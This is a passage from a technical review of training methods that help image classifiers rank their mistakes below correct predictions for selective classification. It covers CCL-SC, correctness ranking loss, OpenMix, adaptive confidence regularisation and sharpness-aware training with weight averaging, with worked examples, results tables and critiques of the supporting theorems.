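The improved head's advantage over the MSP of the same network depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-100, the head had the lower risk at every coverage from 20% to 90%, and from 30% to 90% it also beat SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers with either score. This is an exception to Feng and colleagues' finding, but part of the gap arose because SYNC made the MSP worse. At 50% coverage, the MSP of the SYNC network had a risk of 5.60%, compared with 4.51% for the MSP of the SelectiveNet network, even though the SYNC network was more accurate at full coverage. On Stanford Cars, the SYNC network's two scores performed almost equally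 well.

On CIFAR-100 the MSP remained better. The main comparison for this dataset is between two different networks, with $\gamma = 0.5$ for the selection head and $\gamma = 2.5$ for the MSP. Mishra and colleagues also compare the scores for networks with the same $\gamma$, using three values of $\gamma$ and coverages from 60% to 90%, and the MSP had the lower risk in 11 of these 12 comparisons. With $\gamma = 2.5$ and 60% coverage, the risks were 5.4% for the MSP and 12.8% for the selection head. A user would therefore have to tune $\gamma$ and then check on held-out images which score to use.

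Mishra and colleagues suggest that the MSP is better calibrated during training on ImageNet-100, which would make it a better target there. However, they did not vary calibration separately, and better calibration often does not mean a better ranking of mistakes. They compared SYNC with an ordinary network only at full coverage, where SYNC lowered the error rate by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on ImageNet-100, and they did not test self-adaptive training. Their results show that a selection head can outperform the MSP of its own network, but not how much of SYNC's advantage at lower coverages an ordinary network with the MSP would provide.

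## Contrastive and ranking terms added to the loss

Some methods keep the MSP as the confidence score and change the training loss, for example by training directly on AURC. CCL-SC, correctness ranking loss, OpenMix and adaptive confidence regularisation all add terms to the ordinary classification loss so that mistakes get a lower MSP.

Contrastive learning trains a network by comparing the features of one image, the anchor, with those of related images (positives) and unrelated images (negatives). The loss falls as the anchor's features become more similar to those of the positives and less similar to those of the negatives. In standard supervised contrastive learning, positives have the same label as the anchor and negatives have different labels, regardless of whether the network classifies the images correctly.

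### How CCL-SC uses the network's mistakes

Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, choose the positives and negatives by the network's predictions instead. In their method, CCL-SC, the positives for an anchor labelled "cat" are images that the network correctly classifies as cats. The negatives are images of other classes that it misclassifies as cats. A correctly classified dog is neither a positive nor a negative. The aim is to separate the features of real cats from those of images that the network mistakes for cats.

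A single training batch contains too few mistakes for this, especially with 1,000 classes. CCL-SC therefore keeps two queues, one of recent correct predictions and one of recent mistakes. Each entry holds an image's features, scaled to length 1, and its predicted class. Each queue held 300 entries for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

The entries in a queue come from different moments in training, and their features would not be comparable if the network had changed a lot in between. A second, slowly changing copy of the network therefore computes the stored features. If $\theta$ are the weights of the network in training and $\theta_m$ those of the copy, each training step sets

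$$\theta_m \leftarrow q\,\theta_m + (1-q)\,\theta.$$

With $q = 0.99$, the value for CIFAR-100, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current network at each step.

Let $z$ be the scaled features of an anchor $x$, $P$ its positives in the queue and $N$ its negatives. The product $z \cdot z_p$ is the cosine similarity of two images, which is 1 when their features point in the same direction. The contrastive loss is

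$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{\text{MSP}(x)}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ln\frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. Suppose an anchor with an MSP of 0.95 has one positive at similarity 0.8 and one negative at 0.6. The fraction is $e^8/(e^8+e^6) = 0.88$, and the loss is 0.12. If the negative is instead at similarity 0.9, closer than the positive, the fraction falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.25. For an anchor with an MSP of only 0.40, the same similarities give a loss of 0.53. The MSP weight thus directs training towards confident images whose features resemble those of mistakes.

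The network first trains on cross-entropy alone, for 150 of 300 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 50 of 150 on ImageNet. CCL-SC then makes the slow copy, fills the queues and adds the contrastive loss, with a weight between 0.1 and 1. After training, it discards the copy and the queues, so classifying and scoring a new image takes no more computation than with an ordinary network.

### The theorem about feature variance

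Wu and colleagues motivate CCL-SC with a theorem about a selective loss with the same costs as Chow's rule: 1 for a wrong answer, $\lambda$ for an abstention and 0 for a right answer. For $m$ training examples, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V}{\rho^2}+\frac{4}{\|l\|^2}+\ln\frac{6m}{\delta}\right)}.$$

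The training loss here is a stricter version of the selective loss that also penalises correct answers whose margin is too small. $V$ is the within-class variance of the features, averaged over the classes, $\rho$ depends on the required margins, and $\|l\|$ is the size of the last layer's weights. With everything else fixed, a smaller $V$ lowers the bound.

An upper bound limits how large the loss can be, but lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the loss. One network could have a bound of 0.40 and a true loss of 0.10, while another has a bound of 0.30 and a true loss of 0.12. This bound is also too loose to explain small differences between methods. With 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term adds at least 0.07 even when $V$ is zero, which is more than the error rate of a good CIFAR-10 classifier.

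Halving all the features and doubling the last layer's weights leaves every output the same but cuts $V$ to a quarter, which lowers the bound. The contrastive loss compares only the directions of the features, not their lengths. The printed proof also has a gap at the step where the variance enters. It uses the average effect on an input of a random change in the last layer's weights to limit the largest effect on any training image. The theorem is therefore better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

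Wu and colleagues also tracked the variance during training on CIFAR-100. CCL-SC had the lowest variance, and the methods ranked in the same order by variance as by selective risk. This is a correlation among a handful of methods that also differ in other ways.

### Results and ablations for CCL-SC

On ImageNet, the best rival was self-adaptive training with an entropy term, ranked by MSP. Wu and colleagues took its results from an earlier paper with the same training settings. Because CCL-SC also made the classifier more accurate, they added a comparison at nearly equal accuracy, for which they stopped its training after 100 epochs instead of 150. The selective risks, in percent, were:

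| Coverage | Best rival | CCL-SC | CCL-SC, accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.27 | 26.26 | 27.31 |
| 90% | 21.57 | 20.68 | 21.71 |
| 70% | 12.34 | 11.39 | 12.25 |
| 40% | 3.77 | 2.95 | 3.35 |
| 20% | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

At 70% coverage, CCL-SC had a risk of 11.4%, against 12.3% for the competing method, but matching their accuracy reduced this gap to 0.09 points. The competing method's results had a standard deviation of 0.11 points over three runs, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. At 40% coverage, about half of the gap remained after matching, which is better evidence that CCL-SC improves the ranking. The match is imperfect because stopping early may change how a network ranks its mistakes. The ImageNet comparison also lacks an ordinary network ranked by MSP.

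The last column of the CIFAR-100 comparison shows a version of CCL-SC that uses the positives, negatives and loss of standard supervised contrastive learning.

| Coverage | Ordinary network | Self-adaptive training | CCL-SC | Standard contrastive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.19 | 26.98 | 26.55 | 26.77 |
| 80% | 17.09 | 16.64 | 16.07 | 16.36 |
| 60% | 7.71 | 7.54 | 6.83 | 7.24 |
| 40% | 2.18 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.32 |
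| 30% | 1.29 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

All four networks used the MSP. Between 20% and 40% coverage, CCL-SC did worse than self-adaptive training. The difference was statistically significant only at 30%, where CCL-SC made about 38 mistakes among 3,000 accepted images and self-adaptive training made about 29. Training with both methods and the entropy term lowered the risk at 30% coverage to 1.05%.

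Higher accuracy again explains much of the gain at high coverage. On the 10,000 test images, CCL-SC made 64 fewer mistakes than the ordinary network at full coverage and 82 fewer at 80% coverage. CCL-SC's clearest success was on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive". It had the lowest risk at all 13 coverages tested. At 50% coverage, its risk was 4.9%, compared with 5.4% for the next-best method and 5.9% for the ordinary network.

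Standard contrastive learning, without CCL-SC's special choice of negatives, achieved much of the improvement on CIFAR-100. At 80% coverage, it lowered the risk by 0.73 percentage points, compared with 1.02 for CCL-SC. The MSP weight mattered most at middle coverages. Removing it raised the risk at 50% coverage from 3.95% to 4.52%, above the 4.13% of standard contrastive learning.

When Wu and colleagues replaced the mistakes used as negatives with random images of other classes, the risk at 60% coverage rose from 6.83% to 7.34%, but the risk at 50% coverage or below barely changed. Keeping the mistakes and adding images of other classes raised the risk at 60% coverage to 7.50%. Delaying the contrastive loss had a larger effect on the most confident predictions. Starting it at epoch 250 raised the risk at 30% coverage from 1.26% to 2.22%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training having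 too little time to converge. A shortage of mistakes late in training, which would leave old entries in the queue, could also contribute.

The same tests included several losses designed for calibration. Focal loss had a risk of 5.05% at 10% coverage and 4.25% at 30%, so mistakes were more common among its most confident predictions than among moderately confident ones. CCL-SC had a risk of 0.36% at 10% coverage.

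### Correctness ranking loss

CCL-SC sorts training images by whether the network currently classifies them correctly. A record of the network's past predictions might show more precisely how hard each image is. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) count how often the network has classified each image correctly so far in training. They use the share of correct predictions as a rough estimate of the probability that the network classifies the image correctly. On CIFAR-10, the images with high shares showed whole objects against plain backgrounds, while those with low shares often showed only part of an object or included unrelated objects.

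Correctness ranking loss applies to pairs of images. Let $c_i$ and $c_j$ be the shares of correct predictions for two images, with $c_i > c_j$, and let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be their current confidence scores. The loss for the pair is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; (c_i - c_j) - (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

The loss for a pair of images is zero once the gap in confidence is at least as large as the gap in the record, meaning how often the network has been right about each image. Suppose the network has been right about one image 90% of the time and about another 40% of the time, and their MSPs are 0.95 and 0.80. The loss is $0.50 - 0.15 = 0.35$, and it would reach zero if the second MSP fell to 0.45. Two images with the same record add nothing to the loss.

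A batch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs. To save computation, the method pairs each image only with the next one in the batch, and the last with the first. It adds the resulting loss to cross-entropy. The counts require almost no extra computation, because training already produces a prediction for each image every epoch. Unlike Rabanser's checkpoint score, which uses a similar signal, the method scores a new image with a single run of one network.

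Moon and colleagues tested three types of network on three datasets, with five training runs each. The loss improved average AURC over ordinary training in all nine cases. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, AURC fell from 0.0718 to 0.0618, but accuracy also rose from 75.4% to 76.8%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, accuracy was practically unchanged and AURC fell from 0.0091 to 0.0060, so there the improvement came from the ranking. In six of the nine cases, the single network also had a lower AURC than Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image and the other rivals in the main comparison. (Moon and colleagues count seven, but their published averages show six.)

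The advantage was much smaller for ensembles of five networks. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, an ordinary ensemble had an AURC of 0.0474, and one trained with the ranking loss had 0.0456. On CIFAR-10, the loss did not improve the ensembles at full strength, but at half strength it improved them for two of the three types of network. Moon and colleagues suspect that the full-strength loss makes the five networks too similar, which would remove the disagreement that ensembles rely on.

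In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) retested the loss on CIFAR-10 and found that it improved ranking but somewhat lowered accuracy. With ResNet110, failure AUROC rose from 90.1% to 93.6% and AURC improved from 0.0095 to 0.0066, while accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.6%. With DenseNet, AUROC rose by only 0.6 points and AURC did not improve.

### OpenMix

Both CCL-SC and correctness ranking loss learn only from the training images, which a good network soon classifies almost perfectly. OpenMix creates additional uncertain examples from outliers. According to Zhu and colleagues, outlier exposure fails to improve the ranking because it trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes, and because its outliers look too different from the images that the network gets wrong.

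OpenMix changes both. It adds an extra class for outliers during training, and it blends each outlier $\tilde x$ with a training image $x$:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde x.$$

The target for the blend is a probability of $\lambda$ for the training image's label and $1-\lambda$ for the extra class. For example, if $\lambda = 0.6$ and the blend combines a photo of a dog with an unrelated photo, the targets are 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for the extra class. The method draws $\lambda$ at random from a distribution centred on 0.5, so most blends contain a large share of both images. Unblended images keep their usual targets. After training, the confidence score is the largest probability among the original classes.

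The ablation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet110 shows that neither change is enough alone:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3 | 90.1 | 0.0095 |
| Extra class, outliers not blended | 94.0 | 91.2 | 0.0096 |
| Blended outliers, no extra class | 93.8 | 87.1 | 0.0124 |
| OpenMix | 95.0 | 92.1 | 0.0063 |

In the third row, the outlier's share of the target was split evenly among all the known classes, as in outlier exposure. This lowered AUROC by three points, which supports the first part of the diagnosis.

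The outliers came from a set of 300,000 varied images, with those of CIFAR classes removed. Gaussian noise also helped, though less than real images, so outliers do not need recognisable content to help. On CIFAR-100, OpenMix raised AUROC by 0.9 points and accuracy by 2.5, so much of the improvement in AURC, from 0.0891 to 0.0738, probably came from the higher accuracy. Adding OpenMix to correctness ranking loss on CIFAR-10 with ResNet110 lowered AURC further, from 0.0066 to 0.0045, and more than recovered the lost accuracy.

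Zhu and colleagues' explanation for these results seems to contradict the theorem behind CCL-SC. They divided the average distance between features within a class by the average distance between classes. Outlier exposure lowered this ratio and made the ranking worse, while OpenMix raised it and made the ranking better. They argue that when a network packs each class too tightly, it also pulls in the images it wrongly assigns to that class, so mistakes become hard to tell from correct predictions. They add that spreading features too widely would also be harmful.

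The conflict arises partly because the two groups measure different things. Wu and colleagues bound a loss that includes accuracy, and tighter classes could improve accuracy without improving the ranking. Zhu and colleagues consider only the ranking. CCL-SC also does more than tighten classes, since its negatives push mistakes away from correct predictions with the same predicted class. Neither group varied tightness while holding the rest of the training fixed, so their results do not settle whether tighter classes help or harm the ranking.

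### Adaptive confidence regularisation for several types of input

Some classifiers combine several types of input, such as video, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, trained such networks to recognise actions in video clips. Each type of input has its own encoder, and a fused classifier predicts the action from the features that all the encoders produce. During training, each type of input also has its own classifier.

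In ordinary networks of this kind, the fused classifier was sometimes less confident than one of the single-input classifiers. This happened far more often when the fused prediction was wrong, on all four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined. Their method adds a loss that penalises the drop. With $s$ as the fused MSP and $s_1$ and $s_2$ as those of the single-input classifiers, it is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0,\, s_1 - s) + \max(0,\, s_2 - s)\big].$$

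If the video classifier has a confidence of 0.9, the flow classifier 0.5 and the fused classifier 0.6, the loss is 0.15.

The drop is a useful warning of a mistake, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty might be to raise the confidence of wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy prevents this. When the fused prediction is wrong, cross-entropy penalises high confidence in it, so the easier way to lower the total loss is to lower the confidence of the overconfident single-input classifier. Their measurements on HMDB51, a set of clips from films and the web, fit this account. The loss lowered the average fused confidence of wrong predictions from 0.80 to 0.63, while that of correct ones rose from 0.95 to 0.96.

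Their theoretical argument is weaker. They conclude that a drop in confidence is inconsistent with theory because additional inputs cannot increase the uncertainty about the true class, but that result holds only on average over all cases. Suppose the video makes an action 90% likely, and the classifier then receives the output of a sound detector that is right 80% of the time. If the detector also indicates that action, the probability rises to 97%. If it doesn't, which happens in 26% of cases, the probability should fall to 69%. A good classifier would therefore sometimes become less confident, and the loss would penalise it for doing so.

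The second part of the method creates artificial failures, as OpenMix does, but without outside data. It swaps a block of 32 to 256 consecutive features between the two types of input to simulate inputs that contradict each other. The target moves from the true class towards an extra class in proportion to the block's size. For example, swapping 64 features gives a target of 0.75 for the true class and 0.25 for the extra one.

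The table compares AURC for an ordinary network, correctness ranking loss (CRL), OpenMix and adaptive confidence regularisation (ACR), all with video and optical flow. The last two columns give failure AUROC in percent.

| Dataset | MSP | CRL | OpenMix | ACR | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.0296 | 0.0264 | 0.0242 | 0.0200 | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.1150 | 0.1074 | 0.1121 | 0.1033 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
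| HAC | 0.0429 | 0.0365 | 0.0354 | 0.0274 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.0463 | 0.0492 | 0.0467 | 0.0419 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

On Kinetics-600, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, so ACR's gain there came almost entirely from better ranking. In another test on HMDB51 with different encoders, ACR had the same accuracy as the ordinary network, 85.4%, but raised AUROC from 88.2% to 90.0%.

The older methods, correctness ranking loss and OpenMix, both had a worse AURC than the ordinary network on Kinetics-600 and on HMDB51 with the different encoders. In the HMDB51 test, correctness ranking loss improved AUROC by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy by almost three points, the same trade-off that Zhu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

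Liu and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs, and some of the test sets are small. The percentages for HAC, which contains clips of people, animals and cartoon characters, are consistent with a test set of 218 clips, with 39 mistakes for the ordinary network and 33 for ACR. A few clips could therefore change the result noticeably. The gain on HMDB51 may also be somewhat overstated, because the headline AURC of 0.0200 is the best of four values listed for different strengths of the confidence loss. The other three lie between 0.0231 and 0.0244.

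Each part of the method helped on its own. On HMDB51, the confidence loss alone gave an AURC of 0.0245, and feature swapping alone gave 0.0251. When Liu and colleagues kept the confidence loss but set random features to zero instead of swapping them, AURC was 0.0228, so how the artificial failures are made accounts for a smaller part of the gain.

They also tried the method on still images, treating artworks and photographs of the same kinds of object as two types of input. AURC fell from 0.0302 to 0.0154, but most of that improvement came from better classification, since accuracy rose from 86.0% to 91.5% and AUROC rose by only 1.2 points. A classifier that takes a single image cannot use the method in this form, because it has no second confidence to compare or second set of features to swap.

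## Sharpness-aware training and weight averaging

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) change the final weights of a classifier without changing its classification loss or confidence score. Both were originally designed to improve accuracy on new data. Zhu and colleagues found that both also improve how well the MSP ranks mistakes below correct predictions, and combined them in a method called FMFP (flat minima for failure prediction).

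### Flat and sharp minima

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and its training loss has two valleys. Near $w = 1$ the loss is $0.10 + 50(w-1)^2$, and near $w = 4$ it is $0.12 + 0.5(w-4)^2$. The minimum at 1 is slightly lower but sharp, because moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.60. The minimum at 4 is flat, and the same move raises the loss only from 0.12 to 0.125.

The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss on new data resembles the training loss but is slightly shifted. If both minima shift by 0.1, a network trained to the sharp minimum has a loss of 0.60 on new data, and one trained to the flat minimum has a loss of 0.125. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the link between flatness and accuracy on new data is still disputed, although flatter solutions tend to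 do better in practice under some constraints.

### How SAM updates the weights

SAM minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Finding the worst nearby weights exactly is difficult, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope over this short distance. The steepest way up is then the direction of the gradient. Each training step

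1. computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch of images;
2. moves a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $\tilde\theta = \theta + \rho\, g/\|g\|$;
3. computes a second gradient $\tilde g$ there, on the same batch;
4. returns to $\theta$ and updates it with the second gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

In the one-weight example, let $w = 1.02$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$. The gradient is 2, so an ordinary step subtracts 0.02 and lands on the sharp minimum. SAM first moves to 1.12, where the gradient is 12, then subtracts 0.12 from the original weight and lands at 0.90. After that it alternates between 1.10 and 0.90, so it never settles at the bottom of the sharp valley. In the flat valley, it settles to within about 0.001 of the minimum. With many weights and noisy gradients, this overshooting can push training out of a sharp valley.

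SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Tan and colleagues list variants that reduce this by alternating SAM with ordinary steps or perturbing only some of the weights. Classifying a new image takes the same amount of compute as it does without SAM.

### Weight averaging and FMFP

SWA averages the weights that the network has at different points late in training. If the average already includes $s$ checkpoints and the current weights are $\theta$, the update is

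$$\theta_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{s\,\theta_{\text{SWA}} + \theta}{s+1}.$$

If the one-weight network had checkpoints at 0.90 and 1.10, their average would be 1.00, the bottom of the valley. SWA moves the weights from the sides of a valley towards its middle, whereas SAM makes it hard for them to stay in a narrow valley. An ensemble and Rabanser's checkpoint score both require running several networks on every image, but SWA produces a single network, so only one has to be run.

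FMFP uses SAM's update and also averages the weights. In the CIFAR experiments, Zhu and colleagues started averaging from the ordinary network's checkpoint at epoch 120 of 200 and used a cyclical learning rate. The confidence score is still the MSP.

### Accuracy rises while failure AUROC falls

Zhu and colleagues turned to these methods after tracking ResNet110 during training on CIFAR-10. In the last phases, test accuracy kept rising while failure AUROC fell. They call this "reliable overfitting" and report that it also occurs with other networks and datasets. Stopping early gives a better AUROC but a much less accurate classifier. With flat-minima training, AUROC kept improving until the end.

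AUROC can fall without any harm to the classifier. In the earlier ten-prediction example, correcting a low-confidence mistake would lower AUROC even though it improves AUGRC. Late training may likewise correct the network's low-confidence mistakes and leave the confident ones. We cannot tell from the accuracy and AUROC curves how much of the fall has this harmless cause. However, FMFP matched the ordinary network's final accuracy with a much higher AUROC, so that accuracy did not require the ordinary network's poor ranking.

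### Gains in ranking and gains in accuracy

These are the results for ResNet110, with accuracy and AUROC in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3 | 90.1 | 0.0095 | 73.3 | 84.9 | 0.0891 |
| SAM | 94.8 | 94.2 | 0.0049 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 0.0741 |
| SWA | 94.1 | 93.8 | 0.0058 | 75.6 | 86.7 | 0.0690 |
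| FMFP | 94.4 | 94.1 | 0.0053 | 75.6 | 87.4 | 0.0671 |

On CIFAR-10, SWA ranked mistakes much better than ordinary training even though its classifier was slightly less accurate, so accuracy cannot explain the improvement. SAM alone had the lowest AURC on CIFAR-10, and adding weight averaging did not help, but on CIFAR-100 the combination (FMFP) was best. On both datasets, FMFP also had a lower AURC with this network than correctness ranking loss and OpenMix.

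The formula that gives AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC lets us separate the gain due to accuracy from the gain due to AUROC. The last column below is the share of FMFP's improvement in AUGRC that would remain if AUROC had risen but accuracy had stayed the same. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | Calculated AUGRC | Share from ranking |
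|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 94.3 → 94.4 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 0.0069 → 0.0047 | 97% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 73.3 → 75.6 | 84.9 → 87.4 | 0.0652 → 0.0530 | 40% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 66.0 → 68.5 | 86.2 → 87.7 | 0.0889 → 0.0762 | 26% |

FMFP made a better selective classifier in all three cases, but on the harder datasets most of the benefit came from making fewer mistakes.

Accuracy also explains much of FMFP's large lead over ConfidNet in AURC on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16. FMFP's AURC was 0.0734 and ConfidNet's was 0.1085, but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 87.5% and 87.2%. The difference between AURC and E-AURC depends only on accuracy, and it implies an accuracy of about 74% for FMFP's classifier and about 67% for ConfidNet's. Zhu and colleagues took ConfidNet's results from its original publication.

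Simple averaging achieved most of the gain on CIFAR-10. When Zhu and colleagues averaged all of ResNet110's checkpoints after epoch 100, the network had an AUROC of 93.7% and an accuracy of 94.5%. A greedy version, which chooses checkpoints for their accuracy, raised accuracy to 94.7% but lowered AUROC to 93.1%.

Whether the SAM or SWA part of FMFP helps more depends on the network. In their earlier tests on CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues also used ConvMixer, a network that processes images in patches. SWA raised its AUROC only from 86.3% to 86.6%, while SAM raised it to 87.1% and the two together raised it to 88.0%.

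### Tests by other groups

*SURE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on five types of network. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 88.55% for SWA alone and 88.59% for FMFP, compared with 87.0% for ordinary training. Their AURCs were also close, at 0.0559 and 0.0550, so SWA alone could give nearly the whole benefit on this network without computing SAM's second gradient. With VGG on Tiny-ImageNet, FMFP raised accuracy from 59.5% to 63.0% but did not rank mistakes any better, with AUROC staying at 86.3% to 86.4%.

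Li and colleagues also tested DeiT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, after fine-tuning it for 50 epochs on each CIFAR dataset. Their own method, SURE, extends FMFP with mixed training images, correctness ranking loss and a different final layer. The values are in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
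| SAM | 98.6 | 96.9 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| SWA | 98.4 | 96.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| FMFP | 98.8 | 97.2 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| SURE | 98.9 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 90.9 |

FMFP's benefit carried over to a pretrained transformer, though the gain on CIFAR-100 was less than one point. The CIFAR-10 result is based on few mistakes, about 172 per run for ordinary training and 124 for FMFP. Adding more techniques, as SURE does, did not reliably help. SURE was the most accurate on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it was worse than ordinary training at ranking mistakes below correct predictions.

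Möllenhoff and Khan (2022) compared SAM with ordinary training in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* and reported what appears to be failure AUROC. With ResNet-18, SAM raised it from 92.6% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.9% to 88.7% on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-20, a much smaller network, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.2 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, AUROC fell from 83.2% to 82.7%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

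SAM helped the small network more when Möllenhoff and Khan trained it without data augmentation (random flips and crops that make training images harder to memorise), with gains of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. SAM plausibly helps by reducing overfitting, which would explain the pattern. A small network has less capacity to memorise its training images, and augmentation reduces memorising further, so SAM would have less overfitting to reduce.

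### Does flatness explain the better ranking?

Zhu and colleagues argue that flat minima should widen the gap in confidence between correct predictions and mistakes. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights rarely turn a correct prediction into a mistake, so correct predictions must have a comfortable margin over the other classes.

The last step does not follow, because a wrong prediction can also have a comfortable margin, and small changes to the weights would then leave it wrong and confident. During training, flatness can be measured only on the training images, nearly all of which an accurate network classifies correctly, so it provides little direct information about mistakes on new images. Zhu and colleagues did find that FMFP lowered the confidence of mistakes while roughly maintaining that of correct predictions. This supports the method, but stability alone does not explain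 the result. They also suggest, citing theoretical work, that flat minima make a network rely less on misleading features, such as a background typical of the wrong class.

Their mathematical argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee about how a classifier will do on new data. For $n$ training examples and random nudges $v$ to the weights $w$, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

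$$\mathbb{E}_v[L(w+v)] \;\le\; \hat L(w) + \big(\mathbb{E}_v[\hat L(w+v)] - \hat L(w)\big) + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(C + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the training loss, $L$ is the expected loss on new data, and $C$ depends on the size of the nudges relative to the weights. The middle term is the average rise in training loss under the nudges, so it is small at a flat minimum. Zhu and colleagues conclude that flat minima bring the network closer to the best possible classifier, and that they should therefore bring the network's MSP closer to the ideal score in Chow's rule.

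But the bound concerns expected error, which can fall while the ranking gets worse. They observed this late in training, when accuracy rose and AUROC fell. The bound is also about as loose as the one behind CCL-SC.

They also expected a classifier closer to the ideal to be better at detecting OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, FMFP improved OOD detection by MSP for all three networks. On CIFAR-100, it improved detection for one network but worsened it for two, lowering DenseNet's OOD detection AUROC from 76.8% to 71.3%.

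Flatness is hard to define because it can change while a network's predictions stay the same. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$. Doubling $u$ and halving $v$ leaves every output unchanged, and therefore the ranking of mistakes too, but it changes how sharply the loss curves along each weight.

Tan and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. It was 632 for ordinary training, 584 for label smoothing, 497 for focal loss and 178 for SAM. Focal loss reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training, but it mostly fails to improve the ranking of mistakes. This is only weak evidence against the flatness explanation, because SAM's minimum was much flatter and the curvatures of different losses are not strictly comparable.

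SWA may work for a reason other than flatness. When checkpoints differ only slightly, a network's logits change almost linearly with its weights, so the averaged weights give roughly the average of the checkpoints' logits. Where the checkpoints disagree, averaging reduces the lead of the predicted class. Rabanser's results show that disagreement between late checkpoints signals a mistake, so SWA may lower confidence in wrong predictions much as a small ensemble would. The experiments described here do not separate this effect from that of flatness.

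### Why SAM improves calibration

FMFP greatly improved calibration as well. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found that it reduced the expected calibration error from 15.0% to 2.3%. Tan and colleagues tried to explain SAM's part in such improvements. Let $p$ be the probability of the labelled class at the current weights and $\tilde p$ its probability at the nearby weights that SAM uses. Moving uphill on the loss makes the labelled class less probable. For a single training image, and if the loss does not curve downwards too strongly, they prove that

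$$\tilde p \le e^{-\rho\|g\|/2}\,p.$$

They then compare the loss at the nearby weights, $\tilde L$, with the ordinary loss $L$:

$$\tilde L \ge L - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}.$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the two probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Because $\lambda$ is greater than 1, Tan and colleagues interpret the inequality as an implicit reward for higher entropy, which discourages probabilities close to 1.

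The inequality is too weak to prove this. If $p = 0.95$ and $\tilde p = 0.90$, the ordinary loss is 0.051 and the nearby loss is 0.105, but the right-hand side is −0.021. The two entropy terms never sum to more than zero, so the inequality is less informative than the fact that the nearby loss is higher than the ordinary one. A method that minimises $\tilde L$ also need not minimise a loose lower bound on it.

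Their measurements are more convincing. As they increased $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.2, the entropy rose steadily for two networks on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, the calibration error first fell and then rose, so too large a radius undoes the benefit.

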